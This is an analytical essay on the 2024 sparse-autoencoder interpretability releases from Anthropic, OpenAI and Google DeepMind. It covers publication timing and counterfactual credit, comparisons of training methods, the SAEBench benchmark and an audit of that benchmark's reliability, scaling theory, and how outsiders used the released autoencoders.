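OpenAI cannot have started after reading Anthropic's paper, because the sixteen days between the two papers were too short for the work involved. Training the 16-million-latent SAE meant running GPT-4 on 40 billion tokens and splitting the SAE 512 ways across processors. The team wrote special code for the sparse arithmetic, and reported that a naive implementation could be ten times slower at that scale. For one set of baselines on GPT-2 small, the team tried four learning rates, five penalty strengths and two schedules for reviving dead latents. That is 40 SAEs if they tried every combination, each trained on about 51 billion tokens. The team also had to run the scaling study and get comments on a draft.

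OpenAI's reference list gives access dates of 21 May, the day Anthropic published, for two datasets used in its classification tests, and 24 May for an essay by Goh. Researchers usually fill in such details late, so the manuscript was probably close to finished by then. The Gated baselines and the revised settings for GPT-4 came from work that DeepMind and Anthropic published in April, so OpenAI probably ran these experiments between late April and early June. They could be older if Gao's team first heard about the methods in conversation.

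DeepMind's April paper shows that the team could already train SAEs with 131,072 latents on a model of 7 billion parameters. The decision to cover every layer and release the results could have come before or after 21 May. Lieberum and colleagues justify the release partly by pointing out that earlier work on modern models had mostly used a single layer, often of a proprietary model, and they cite both Anthropic and OpenAI, but this does not show when the team made the decision.

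A rough calculation suggests that the training itself could have fitted into the 71 days. An SAE with 131,072 latents took about a day on eight of Google's chips. If all 2,000 or so SAEs in the release had taken that long, finishing in 30 days would have required about 67 groups of eight chips, or some 530 chips. The true number could be higher or lower because some SAEs were much wider and many were narrower, and the estimate leaves out the computation needed to produce the activations. Even so, 530 chips is a modest number for Google. The dates therefore don't rule out that DeepMind decided on the scale of Gemma Scope after seeing its rivals' releases.

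According to Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (2024), the team did not know at first whether SAEs would work, and it invested in larger infrastructure as its confidence grew. For example, it improved how it shuffled the training data, a step that keeps SAEs from learning patterns in the data's order. Its first method for large datasets made every job read all the data, which took hours and later days. The replacement splits the data into pieces small enough to shuffle in memory. With 100 gigabytes of memory per job, two passes can shuffle 10 terabytes and three can shuffle a petabyte.

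Anthropic (2024) reported in its April notes that it had hired ten interpretability staff during 2023. Only 12 of the Sonnet paper's 26 authors had also worked on the one-layer paper. A rival starting in May 2024 could have copied the methods from the notes within days, but would have needed much longer to build the systems and the team.

### Discoveries that several groups make at once

Historians and sociologists have collected many cases in which several people made the same discovery separately. In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148, including calculus, under the title *Are Inventions Inevitable?* They argued that once the surrounding knowledge exists, a discovery tends to follow, regardless of who makes it. The sociologist Robert Merton called such cases multiples, and in 1961 he argued that they are the norm. One of his reasons was that researchers who see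 a rival publish often drop their own work, leaving no record for historians to count.

As with the 2023 papers, when several teams make the same discovery independently, the first usually deserves little counterfactual credit. Scientific rewards do not follow this rule closely. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied races between teams working out the structure of the same protein, and found that losing teams published almost as often as winners but received fewer citations. The economist Michaël Bikard compared pairs of papers reporting the same discovery, one from a university and one from a company, and found that inventors were less likely to build on the university's version. Two reports of the same finding can therefore have different effects, which matters when one company publishes a viewer and another publishes weights.

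The SAE work of 2024 contains several clear multiples. By early June, at least four groups had proposed a remedy for shrinkage:

- Benjamin Wright and Lee Sharkey adjusted the strength of each latent after training.
- DeepMind's team published the Gated design.
- Glen Taggart, a researcher outside the three companies, used an activation rule he called ProLU.
- OpenAI's team adopted TopK.

Gao and his co-authors point out that Taggart's ProLU is the same rule as JumpReLU, a name that dates from 2019. DeepMind's JumpReLU paper came out in July, after Taggart's work, and added a new loss and the proof behind its training method.

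The programmes also arrived separately at some of the same smaller ideas, including an encoder initialisation that Anthropic and OpenAI developed concurrently. OpenAI and DeepMind separately found that training a ReLU SAE with a weak penalty and imposing a stricter rule afterwards is sometimes better than training with a strong penalty. Anthropic and OpenAI suggested within 16 days of each other that a mixture of experts, which runs only part of a network on each input, could reduce the compute SAEs need.

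The 2023 papers explain much of this convergence. Once SAEs had worked on small models, every well-funded interpretability team could see that the next step was to try larger ones and that dead latents and shrinkage were obstacles, as Bricken and colleagues had written. The convergence is therefore good evidence that someone would have tried SAEs on a frontier model in 2024. It is weaker evidence that the method works than three fully independent confirmations would have been, because the teams shared much of their design and could have shared its mistakes.

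### What a head start of 16 days is worth

Suppose a finding is worth a fixed amount for each month researchers have it sooner. The counterfactual credit for it is that amount multiplied by the number of months it would have been delayed without its authors. Anthropic published the finding that SAEs yield interpretable latents in a large production model 16 days before OpenAI did, so the obvious estimate of the delay is half a month.

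That estimate confuses two different quantities. The gap separates two dates that both occurred in a world where Anthropic had published. The delay depends on $T'$, the date on which OpenAI would have published if Anthropic had not:

$$\text{delay} = T' - T_{\text{Anthropic}} = \text{gap} + (T' - T_{\text{OpenAI}})$$

The term in brackets is zero only if Anthropic had no effect on when OpenAI published. The table uses invented values for OpenAI's response to show how much the term matters.

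| What OpenAI would have done | Delay in months |
|---|---|
| Published a week earlier, with no rival paper to discuss | 0.3 |
| Published on the same date | 0.5 |
| Published two months later, with no rival to hurry it | 2.5 |
| Published six months later, without Anthropic's earlier notes, drafts and conversations | 6.5 |

The same 16-day gap is compatible with delays that differ by a factor of more than 20. Only the paper of 21 May is removed in the first three rows, but Anthropic's whole SAE programme since 2023 is removed in the last, including the baseline design and scaling method that OpenAI used. The claim that Anthropic's work was replaceable is much more plausible for the paper than for the programme.

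The calculation also assumes that OpenAI's paper could fully replace Anthropic's, but OpenAI's paper had no steering experiments on the large model and did not relate how common a concept is to the width needed to find it. Suppose that 60% of the Sonnet paper's value was also in OpenAI's paper, with a delay of half a month, and that the other 40% would have taken six months to appear. The average delay is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 6 = 2.7 months, and almost 90% of it comes from the part that OpenAI did not duplicate. If these proportions are anywhere near right, the order of publication matters much less than what each company left out.

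Measuring each team's contribution by what would be lost without it gives too little credit when two teams can replace each other. Suppose the basic finding is worth 10 if it arrives on 21 May, 9.5 if it arrives on 6 June, and nothing if neither company produces it. Removing Anthropic loses 0.5 and removing OpenAI loses nothing, so the two teams together get credit for 0.5 out of 10, although they produced all of it.

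The Shapley value, a game theory rule for dividing a joint product, avoids this by averaging what each team adds over every order in which the teams could have joined. Anthropic adds 10 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, for an average of 5.25. OpenAI adds 9.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, for an average of 4.75. A funder deciding whether to support one more team should use the first method, because it wants to know what its money would change. A prize committee dividing credit among all the contributors would find the second more useful.

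### Which releases were replaceable

By this reasoning, the main finding of Anthropic's May paper, that SAEs scale, was the one other labs were most likely to have reached on their own. OpenAI had almost certainly trained its GPT-4 SAE by then, and DeepMind had named scaling as a goal. Other labs were less likely to have matched the detailed evidence about Sonnet's latents, because only Anthropic could run experiments on Sonnet, and neither OpenAI nor DeepMind published comparable experiments on its own largest models that summer.

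The fix for shrinkage was the most replaceable part of OpenAI's paper, because three other remedies were already available when the paper came out. The estimate of how much of GPT-4's ability the SAE preserved was much less replaceable, because only OpenAI had the models needed to make it.

Being early did matter for DeepMind's Gated design, since OpenAI and Anthropic both tested it within weeks. JumpReLU closely resembled Taggart's work, and others would probably have developed some form of it without DeepMind.

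Gemma Scope came out last, 71 days after Anthropic's paper, but it was the first of the three releases to give outsiders SAEs for every layer of a capable open model. Its counterfactual value depends on when, if ever, someone else would have released a comparable set, rather than on its release date.

Gemma Scope's release date probably didn't depend only on research speed either. Google announced the SAEs on the day it released the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, which they partly cover. Nanda coordinated the launch with several groups inside the company, and the paper's acknowledgements include Gemma staff who helped with integration. If the model had been ready in June or September, the gap would have been quite different even with the same research.

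### What outsiders cannot see

None of the three teams says in its paper that it hurried or held back because of a rival, but this is weak evidence that none did, since researchers rarely write such things. The dates are consistent with OpenAI's staff rushing to publish once Anthropic's paper was out, or having planned on early June all along. They are also consistent with Anthropic's staff knowing that OpenAI was close to finishing.

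Unpublished work is a larger gap in the evidence. Merton's point about abandoned research applies more strongly to companies, which can keep even finished results private. Another laboratory might have trained a large SAE in early 2024 and abandoned the work when Anthropic published, in which case the finding depended less on any one team than it appears to. Or a laboratory might have tried and failed without reporting it, which would suggest that the successful teams had skills others lacked. The three companies also chose what to reveal about their own work, and none gave the start date of its largest run.

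Bricken read a draft of OpenAI's paper before 6 June, but Gao and his co-authors do not say when. If he read it before Anthropic published its results on 21 May, at least one of Anthropic's authors already knew of OpenAI's results, and Anthropic could have chosen its publication date with them in mind. If he read it later, OpenAI was still taking comments from a competitor in the last two weeks before its release.

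## Direct comparisons of the three laboratories' training methods

For their largest projects, Anthropic used ReLU with an L1 penalty, OpenAI used TopK and Google DeepMind used JumpReLU. Their headline results can't be used to determine which method works best, because the models, layers, widths and training data also differed. A fair comparison requires training every method on the same activations at the same width, then comparing reconstruction errors at the same L0.

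Nobody can directly compare the Sonnet and GPT-4 SAEs on the same activations, because neither company released its SAE weights or language model, and an SAE works only on activations from the model it was trained on. To compare the methods at that scale, one company would have to train the other's design on its own model. OpenAI came closest when it trained ReLU baselines on GPT-4 with settings from Anthropic's April notes, but OpenAI tuned both the baselines and its own SAEs. The rest of the evidence comes from smaller models.

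### The laboratories' own tests

| Test | Model | Methods | Width | Outcome on reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June 2024 | GPT-2 small | ReLU, ProLU, Gated, TopK | 32,768 | TopK about level with Gated, ahead of ReLU and ProLU |
| Anthropic, June 2024 | Its own models | ReLU, Gated, TopK | 262,144 in one run | Gated and TopK about level, both well ahead of ReLU |
| Google DeepMind, July 2024 | Gemma 2 9B | Gated, TopK, JumpReLU | 131,072 | JumpReLU ahead of Gated, level with TopK or slightly ahead |

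OpenAI and DeepMind each ran tests in which their own method came first or tied for first. This can happen without bad faith, because a team knows the best settings for its own method but has to guess them for a rival's.

OpenAI's researchers plot the gaps as curves without quantifying them. No single figure would describe the gap between TopK and ReLU, because it grows with SAE width. The clearest figure for how much worse ReLU performs comes from DeepMind's April tests on Gemma-7B, where the standard ReLU SAE raised the model's loss about twice as much as a Gated SAE with the same L0.

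DeepMind's July test took more care in training the competing methods. Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained each SAE on 8 billion tokens, until the error stopped falling. They trained the TopK SAEs with the extra loss that OpenAI uses to reduce dead latents, and the Gated SAEs with both the original loss and an improved one. They concluded that JumpReLU was "a mild improvement" on existing methods.

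Google DeepMind left ProLU out of its comparison because OpenAI had already found that it reconstructed less well than Gated or TopK. ProLU and the Gated encoder both amount to the JumpReLU rule, but ProLU, Gated and JumpReLU differ in how training sets the thresholds. The same kind of encoder therefore did worse than TopK with one training method and at least as well with another.

An experiment in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* supports the same conclusion. After training SAEs with TopK, OpenAI's researchers replaced TopK with a single fixed threshold for all latents. The error stayed the same as long as the threshold let through no more latents than the SAE had used in training. Above that number, the threshold gave a higher error than TopK, but the difference almost vanished for SAEs trained with two values of $k$ at once.

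Anthropic had no new design of its own in its June test, and it had spent more effort tuning the standard ReLU SAE than the Gated and TopK SAEs. For example, it had not implemented OpenAI's extra loss for dead latents. Any bias in tuning should have favoured ReLU, which makes the clear win for Gated and TopK more convincing.

Anthropic's checks on interpretability were less conclusive. In the blind test, people scored latents by hand without seeing the weakest activations, because these look different in each design and would have revealed which SAE a latent came from. The test therefore left out the range where the designs differ most. Anthropic also had a language model describe 200 to 250 latents from each of four SAEs and predict their activity. A TopK SAE with $k$ = 20 and a Gated SAE scored as well as a standard SAE with a strong penalty and a far larger reconstruction error. But the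 new designs have fewer weak activations, which may simply make their activity easier to predict.

In Anthropic's comparison, the new designs had a smaller error than the standard SAE and also differed in how often their latents were active. At an L0 of about 37, the Gated SAE had 4,998 latents active on more than 0.1% of tokens, while the standard SAE had 360. For latents active on more than 1% of tokens, the counts were 8 and 13, respectively. The Gated SAE therefore spread its activity over many moderately common latents, while the standard SAE relied more on rare ones.

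### SAEBench

These tests mostly compared reconstruction, and Anthropic's researchers wrote in June 2024 that the available evaluations did not get at what they cared about, such as whether an SAE helps to debug or steer a model. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, tried to close that gap. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on the middle layers of two open models, Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The SAEs had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000, and each was scored on eight measures:

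- Loss recovered is the usual test of how well the language model predicts text when it runs on the SAE's reconstructions.
- Automated interpretability is the share of correct guesses a language model makes about where a latent is active, using a description it wrote itself.
- Sparse probing tests whether one latent, or a few, can identify a known concept such as sentiment.
- Feature absorption counts cases where a latent for a general concept is silent on some examples because a more specific latent has taken them over.
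- RAVEL tests whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French.
- Unlearning tests whether suppressing latents removes the model's knowledge of hazardous biology without harming its other knowledge.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts from a classifier that has confused two concepts, such as profession and gender, and tests whether switching off a few latents separates them.
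- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) tests whether switching off the latents for one category harms only the classifier for that category.

At L0 values below 100, the designs differed clearly in loss recovered. BatchTopK did best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and ReLU. BatchTopK is a variant of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens, as OpenAI's team had said it would prefer, instead of the number on each token. Between L0 values of 100 and 500, most of the differences shrank, but ReLU and P-annealing still did worse than the others.

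SAEs with better reconstruction did not reliably score better on other metrics. P-annealing beat Gated on absorption, although Gated recovered more of the loss. Matryoshka SAEs were in the lower half of the reconstruction ranking but had the best scores on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP at L0 values from 40 to 200. Karvonen and colleagues put the Matryoshka SAEs' lead on absorption and SCR at 30–40%.

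ReLU SAEs, the oldest design, did worse than all the others on absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and loss recovered. But they did about as well as the rest on unlearning, and the widest ones, at L0 values above 200, were the best at identifying a concept from a single latent.

The benchmark is not fully independent of the three companies. Most of its authors worked elsewhere, but Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy had co-written DeepMind's SAE papers, and Samuel Marks was at Anthropic. Nanda had also proposed both BatchTopK and Matryoshka with Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask. However, the ranking did not favor DeepMind, since TopK reconstructed activations better than either of the company's own designs.

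### Matryoshka autoencoders

Matryoshka SAEs, which Bussmann, Leask and Nanda described in December 2024, address a flaw that all the designs of that summer share. Suppose a model represents "mammal" and "pig" as separate features. An SAE with one latent for each needs both active on every token about pigs. If the pig latent's direction also includes the mammal direction, the mammal latent can stay off without changing the reconstruction. Training for sparsity favors this arrangement because it uses one fewer active latent. Someone who uses the mammal latent to find mammals will then miss the pigs, and the reconstruction error won't show the problem.

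A Matryoshka SAE nests several dictionaries inside one another. The first few latents must reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on up to the full width. The smallest group has no room for a pig latent, for example, so its mammal latent has to be active on pigs. The specific latents go in the outer groups. Nesting reduces accuracy somewhat at the full width, because the inner latents serve several reconstructions at once.

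On Pythia-160M, Matryoshka SAEs lost their lead on SCR. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a model this small may not represent concepts such as professions clearly enough for the test to work. Many of the 2024 comparisons used GPT-2 small, a model of similar size, so their rankings may not hold for larger models either.

### How far the benchmark can be trusted

In May 2026 David Chanin, a co-author of SAEBench, published *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of six of the benchmark's measures. He first ran each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed, so any difference between the scores was noise. He used the spread to calculate how far apart the scores from two single runs must be before the difference is likely to be real.

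| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, newer version with 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, original version with 5 datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents switched off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents switched off | 0.094 | 0.083 |

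For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. SCR and TPP also failed more basic checks. When Chanin followed four SAEs through training, both scores got worse over time if he switched off 500 latents, which would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. When he switched off 10, SCR still fell for two of the four. He then trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions, so he could measure directly how well each SAE had found them. When he switched off many latents, the SAEs with higher SCR scores tended to be worse.

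This weakens two of Matryoshka's five wins. A third, on sparse probing, used the original, very noisy version of the test, and Karvonen and colleagues had found that probing scores fell within a narrow range. The RAVEL result is more reliable because that measure is repeatable. Chanin did not audit absorption, which he regards as a test for one particular fault and not a general measure of quality. Matryoshka was designed with that sort of fault in mind, so its lead on absorption is believable but is little evidence of how well it performs otherwise.

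In the same audit, Chanin trained four versions of the Matryoshka SAE, each with three random seeds. The versions differed by more than chance would explain on only seven of 34 scores, four of which measured reconstruction. On several of the other scores, a different version came out best with each seed. The rankings from different measures were also nearly unrelated, with an average rank correlation of 0.08, compared with 0.44 for SAEs that differed a lot. The 2024 designs, Gated, TopK and JumpReLU, are closely related too, so a single run of the practical tests is unlikely to rank them reliably.

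### What the scaling laws leave out

OpenAI found that its four quality measures generally improved as SAEs got wider. SAEBench's results were more mixed. Wider SAEs of every design scored better on loss recovered and automated interpretability but worse on absorption, which none of OpenAI's measures tested. Absorption worsened only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs and more for the other designs. SCR also fell with width for most designs.

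Part of the decline could come from too little training. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs of every width on the same 500 million tokens. On GPT-2 small, OpenAI found that the number of tokens needed for the error to settle grows roughly as the width to the power 0.6. By that rule, an SAE with 65,000 latents needs about five times as many tokens as one with 4,000.

Even with enough training, the extra latents may go to features the SAE has already found. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Eric Michaud, Liv Gorton and Tom McGrath treat training as dividing $N$ latents among the features in the data. They number the features from most to least common and assume that feature $i$ occurs with frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$.

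If every feature is a single direction that is either present or absent, each feature needs only one latent. An extra latent is then always best used for the most common feature that lacks one, and the error falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. This agrees with Anthropic's observation that common concepts get their own latents before rare ones.

A feature manifold, such as the circle that some models use for the days of the week, behaves differently. When the three researchers trained small SAEs on points from a circle, the loss kept falling as they added latents, up to several dozen, because each latent could cover a shorter arc. Suppose that the loss on any one feature falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$ when it gets $n_i$ latents. The total loss is lowest when an extra latent would help every feature equally, which requires

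$$n_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features with at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, the commonest features take most of the latents, and the number of features found grows only as

$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With invented values of $\alpha$ = 0.5 and $\beta$ = 0.2, the exponent is 0.8, so an SAE 100 times wider would find only about 40 times as many features. A single manifold can be enough to limit how many features an SAE finds. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

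In this model, the error falls as a power law in both cases, with an exponent equal to the smaller of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so the published scaling curves are not enough to determine which case applies. For GPT-4 at $k$ = 32, for example, the reducible error in OpenAI's formula falls as roughly $n^{-0.16}$, which is consistent with either case. The number of live latents in an SAE is therefore not a count of distinct features.

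Michaud, Gorton and McGrath do not claim that real SAEs waste latents in this way, since nobody knows the true frequencies of a model's features or the shapes of its manifolds. One of their experiments suggests that the problem may be mild. When the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, extra latents soon stopped improving the SAEs, and the SAEs did not tile the shape. The analysis assumes that each latent serves only one feature, which absorption contradicts.

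### Which differences lasted

The lasting improvement of 2024 was to stop penalising the strength of active latents. OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the SAEBench team all found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty reconstructed worse than the newer designs at the same L0, on several models. The newer designs also did better on at least two other measures, absorption and RAVEL.

The ranking of Gated, TopK and JumpReLU has been much less consistent. DeepMind found JumpReLU at least as good as TopK, while SAEBench ranked TopK higher. Different amounts of training could explain the disagreement, since DeepMind trained each SAE on 8 billion tokens and SAEBench used 500 million. The three designs are best seen as small variations on one method.

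Ease of use seems to have mattered more than small differences in error. According to a later forum post, *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good*, most people who train SAEs avoid JumpReLU because BatchTopK is much easier to train and is reputed to be as good as anything available. The post recommends the version of JumpReLU that Anthropic described in January 2025, and attributes its slow uptake to the lack of sample code, benchmarks or theory in the original note. This is one practitioner's impression, but it suggests that DeepMind's activation rule has lasted better than DeepMind's way of training it.

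The coordinates in which an SAE receives its activations, which all the 2024 comparisons held fixed, may matter as much as the activation rule. In *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, Xiao and Wilson (2026) trained TopK SAEs on artificial data with known features and changed only the coordinates of the data. Some directions in a model's output scores can be stretched far more than others, which makes errors along them dominate the loss. When the largest stretch was 100 times the smallest, removing the stretching before training raised the match between the learned and true directions from 0.51 to 0.91. But when they generated the features in the stretched coordinates, removing the stretching lowered the match from 0.84 to 0.48. These results show that an SAE with an unchanged design can find quite different features in the same information. The method applies to activations close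 to a model's output, so it does not transfer directly to the middle-layer SAEs of 2024.

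## Who used the released autoencoders

Chanin could audit the benchmark measures on a Gemma Scope SAE because Google DeepMind had published the SAE's weights. Anthropic and OpenAI did not publish the weights of their largest SAEs.

### What each release allowed

| What an outsider can do | Claude 3 Sonnet (Anthropic) | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | GPT-2 small (OpenAI) | Gemma 2 (Google DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
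| Browse latents and the text that activates them | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Download the SAE | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Run the SAE on new text | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Change a latent and watch the output | One latent, for 24 hours | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copy the training method | From the paper and notes | From the paper and code | From the paper and code | From the papers and a notebook |

*Llama Scope* (2024), which describes a suite of SAEs for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, reports that all three companies trained their largest SAEs on private text. This limits what outsiders can check even when they have the weights. For example, Anthropic found that a concept's frequency in the training data largely determines whether it gets its own latent. Outsiders could repeat that test on one layer of Gemma 2 9B, for which Gemma Scope has enough widths, but they would have to estimate the frequencies from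 other text. The Llama Scope team trained on SlimPajama, a public dataset, so anyone can count how often a concept occurs in it, but Llama Scope has only two widths per layer.

The smaller SAEs need little hardware to use. An SAE with 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 2B has an encoder and a decoder of 16,384 × 2,304 weights each, about 75 million weights or 0.3 gigabytes in total. The version with a million latents takes about 19 gigabytes, which is more than the language model.

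Software written outside Google also made the weights easier to use. Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it*, the download page for part of a later release, shows how to load an SAE in a few lines of Python with SAELens, an open library that Joseph Bloom started. People without a graphics card can use Neuronpedia, where, according to its *Introduction*, visitors can test latents on their own text, steer a model and trace its circuits without installing anything.

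### Open autoencoders before Gemma Scope

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. Lin (2025) recalls in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* that the project began as a game in which players explained neurons. They submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 he dropped the game to support researchers who work with SAEs.

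Bloom, who was in MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, made SAEs for GPT-2 small. Neuronpedia published a page for each of their latents, about 295,000 in all. In March 2024, *Announcing Neuronpedia* invited other researchers to submit their SAEs for hosting.

By June 2024, Samuel Marks and his co-authors had released SAEs for Pythia-70M, Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski had released transcoders for GPT-2 small, and the research organisation Apollo Research had released SAEs trained to preserve a small model's predictions. Outsiders could therefore download SAEs, steer with them and trace circuits, but only in models far weaker than the ones people used.

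Hardware was part of the reason. Lin wrote in his Manifund funding request, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*, that he had spent all his grants by 9 February 2024 and was paying for the site himself. He asked for $250,000 to run it for a year. The site's servers could handle GPT-2 small without graphics cards, but he expected even GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, to need expensive ones. Gemma 2 9B is about six times that size.

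Some outsiders got the Gemma SAEs early. On 19 July 2024, twelve days before the release, Lieberum offered early access when posting the JumpReLU paper.

### Measures of use

Public data give only a rough idea of how many people used the SAEs. The likes in the table are for Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res*, the Hugging Face repository of residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 2 2B. The traffic rank is an estimate from Similarweb's *Top 10 neuronpedia.org Competitors* (2026).

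| Date | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Likes for the Gemma 2 2B residual-stream SAEs | 6 |
| March 2025 | Language models covered by Neuronpedia | 11 |
| September 2025 | Likes for the same SAEs | 14 |
| March 2026 | Models on Hugging Face that cite the Gemma Scope paper | 8 |
| April 2026 | Neuronpedia's rank among the world's websites | 1,165,089 |
| October 2026 | Language models covered by Neuronpedia | 40 |

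Likes are a poor measure of use, since a script can download the weights a thousand times without adding a like. The field is also small, so even if most of its researchers used the autoencoders heavily, the figures would look negligible next to those for a popular language model.

Similarweb estimated that the average visit to Neuronpedia lasted 49 seconds and covered two pages. It ranked the website where Anthropic publishes its interpretability papers 177,408th, far above Neuronpedia. If these estimates are roughly right, many more people read Anthropic's papers than tried out SAEs on Neuronpedia. But the estimates leave out researchers who download the weights or call Neuronpedia from their own programs, and they are probably the heaviest users.

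The number of models on Neuronpedia nearly quadrupled in about 18 months. This measures how much material is available and is weak evidence of how many people use it. In March 2025, Lin reported more than 60 million latents, far more than anyone could read.

### Citing the paper and using the weights

Papers that cite Gemma Scope provide better evidence, if we separate those that ran the SAEs from those that only mention them. *Group-SAE* (2024), which proposes training SAEs with less compute by grouping a model's layers, and *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) both cite the Gemma Scope paper. A citation alone does not show that anyone loaded the weights, and a total citation count would treat these papers the same as ones that depended on the release.

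*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) depended on the released weights. Joshua Engels and Max Tegmark of MIT wrote it with Logan Riggs, who had co-written the September 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues. They asked what an SAE's reconstruction error consists of. If it were random noise, nobody could predict it from the original activation.

They ran 300 passages of 1,024 tokens through the language models and dropped the first 200 tokens of each, leaving about 247,000 activations. They fitted a linear regression on 150,000 of these to predict the SAE's error from the activation, and tested it on the other 97,000. About half of the error vector, and over 90% of the variation in its size, was predictable. SAEs therefore fail systematically, so an SAE's error on a token can be estimated without running the SAE.

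The three researchers also wanted to see how the result changed with width and sparsity, so they needed many SAEs for the same activations. They chose layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B because Gemma Scope has the most SAEs for those layers. They left Llama Scope out of this part because it had only one sparsity level per SAE width.

The regression needed about 300,000 tokens. Training a single Gemma Scope SAE with 131,072 latents takes 8 billion tokens, about 26,000 times more. Gemma Scope has seven widths for the residual stream at layer 20 of the 9B model, and training one SAE at each width takes 60 billion tokens in total:

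| Width | Training tokens | Days on eight TPU chips |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 4 billion | 0.06 |
| 32,768 | 8 billion | 0.25 |
| 65,536 | 8 billion | 0.5 |
| 131,072 | 8 billion | 1 |
| 262,144 | 8 billion | 2 |
| 524,288 | 8 billion | 4 |
| 1,048,576 | 16 billion | 16 |

The last column starts from Google DeepMind's figure of about a day for the SAE with 131,072 latents and assumes that the time per step grows in proportion to width. The total is about 24 days, or about 120 days with five sparsity levels at each width. These totals are for one layer of one model and exclude the compute needed to produce the activations.

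The researchers could have spent less than that by training more briefly, as Karvonen and colleagues did for their benchmark. But shorter training is a particular problem for a study of what SAEs cannot reconstruct, because some of a briefly trained SAE's error would disappear with more training. Without the release, Engels and his co-authors could probably have written a smaller paper on fewer SAEs, with more doubt about what the error meant.

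*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests whether the labels that language models write for latents still hold when the text changes language, script or wording. Its researchers used public models, SAEs and labels to audit "the interpretability stack practitioners actually use". Their main model was Gemma 3 27B, with SAEs from Google's second release, one per layer, each with 16,384 latents. They repeated the main analyses on the 1B and 12B models and found the same overall pattern, which also appeared on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

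The three Gemma models have 136 layers in total, so the study needed at least 136 SAEs. Each activation in the largest model consists of 5,376 numbers of 4 bytes each. If Google trained on 4 billion tokens, as it had for the narrowest SAEs in the first release, the activations take about 86 terabytes for one layer and about 5.3 petabytes for all 62. A university group is unlikely to collect that much data to check labels. The aim was also to audit the public tools, which training private SAEs would not have done.

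*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) depends much less on the release. For one comparison, its researchers trained their own SAEs on 50 million tokens of activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with five random seeds for each setting, and reported results for Gemma Scope SAEs separately. At the speed Google DeepMind reported, eight TPU chips would process 50 million tokens in about nine minutes, even at a width of 131,072. Short runs are therefore practical for people who study training methods, and they need to train SAEs themselves anyway. Without Gemma Scope, the paper's researchers would have lost a reference point but could still have done most of the work.

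Google DeepMind's announcement of its second release, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), links to three studies that the company says the first release made possible. They concern hallucination, uncovering a model's hidden knowledge, and training safer models. Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who both worked on Gemma Scope, co-wrote all three. The studies show that the weights were useful, but they are weak evidence that people unconnected to the team used them.

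Use by a competitor is better evidence that a release is useful. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski built Circuit Tracer, a tool for mapping the steps inside a model, as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. For Gemma 2 2B, it uses the transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope. A public tool of this kind needs a language model and transcoders that anyone can download, and Anthropic had released neither for Claude.

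### Who publishes autoencoders now

In October 2026, Neuronpedia listed 35 releases of SAEs and related tools and named the publisher of each. The list shows what kinds of people work with such tools, but it covers people who trained or built something, so it leaves out those who only ran Gemma Scope.

| Publisher | Releases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals with no organisation listed | 14 | David Chanin, Andy Arditi, Joseph Bloom |
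| Companies | 9 | Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba, Goodfire |
| University groups | 5 | Fudan University, Stanford, MIT Media Lab |
| Anthropic's fellowship programme | 3 | Circuit Tracer |
| Other research organisations | 2 | EleutherAI, Apollo Research |
| Anonymous, under peer review | 2 | SAEs for Pythia-70M |

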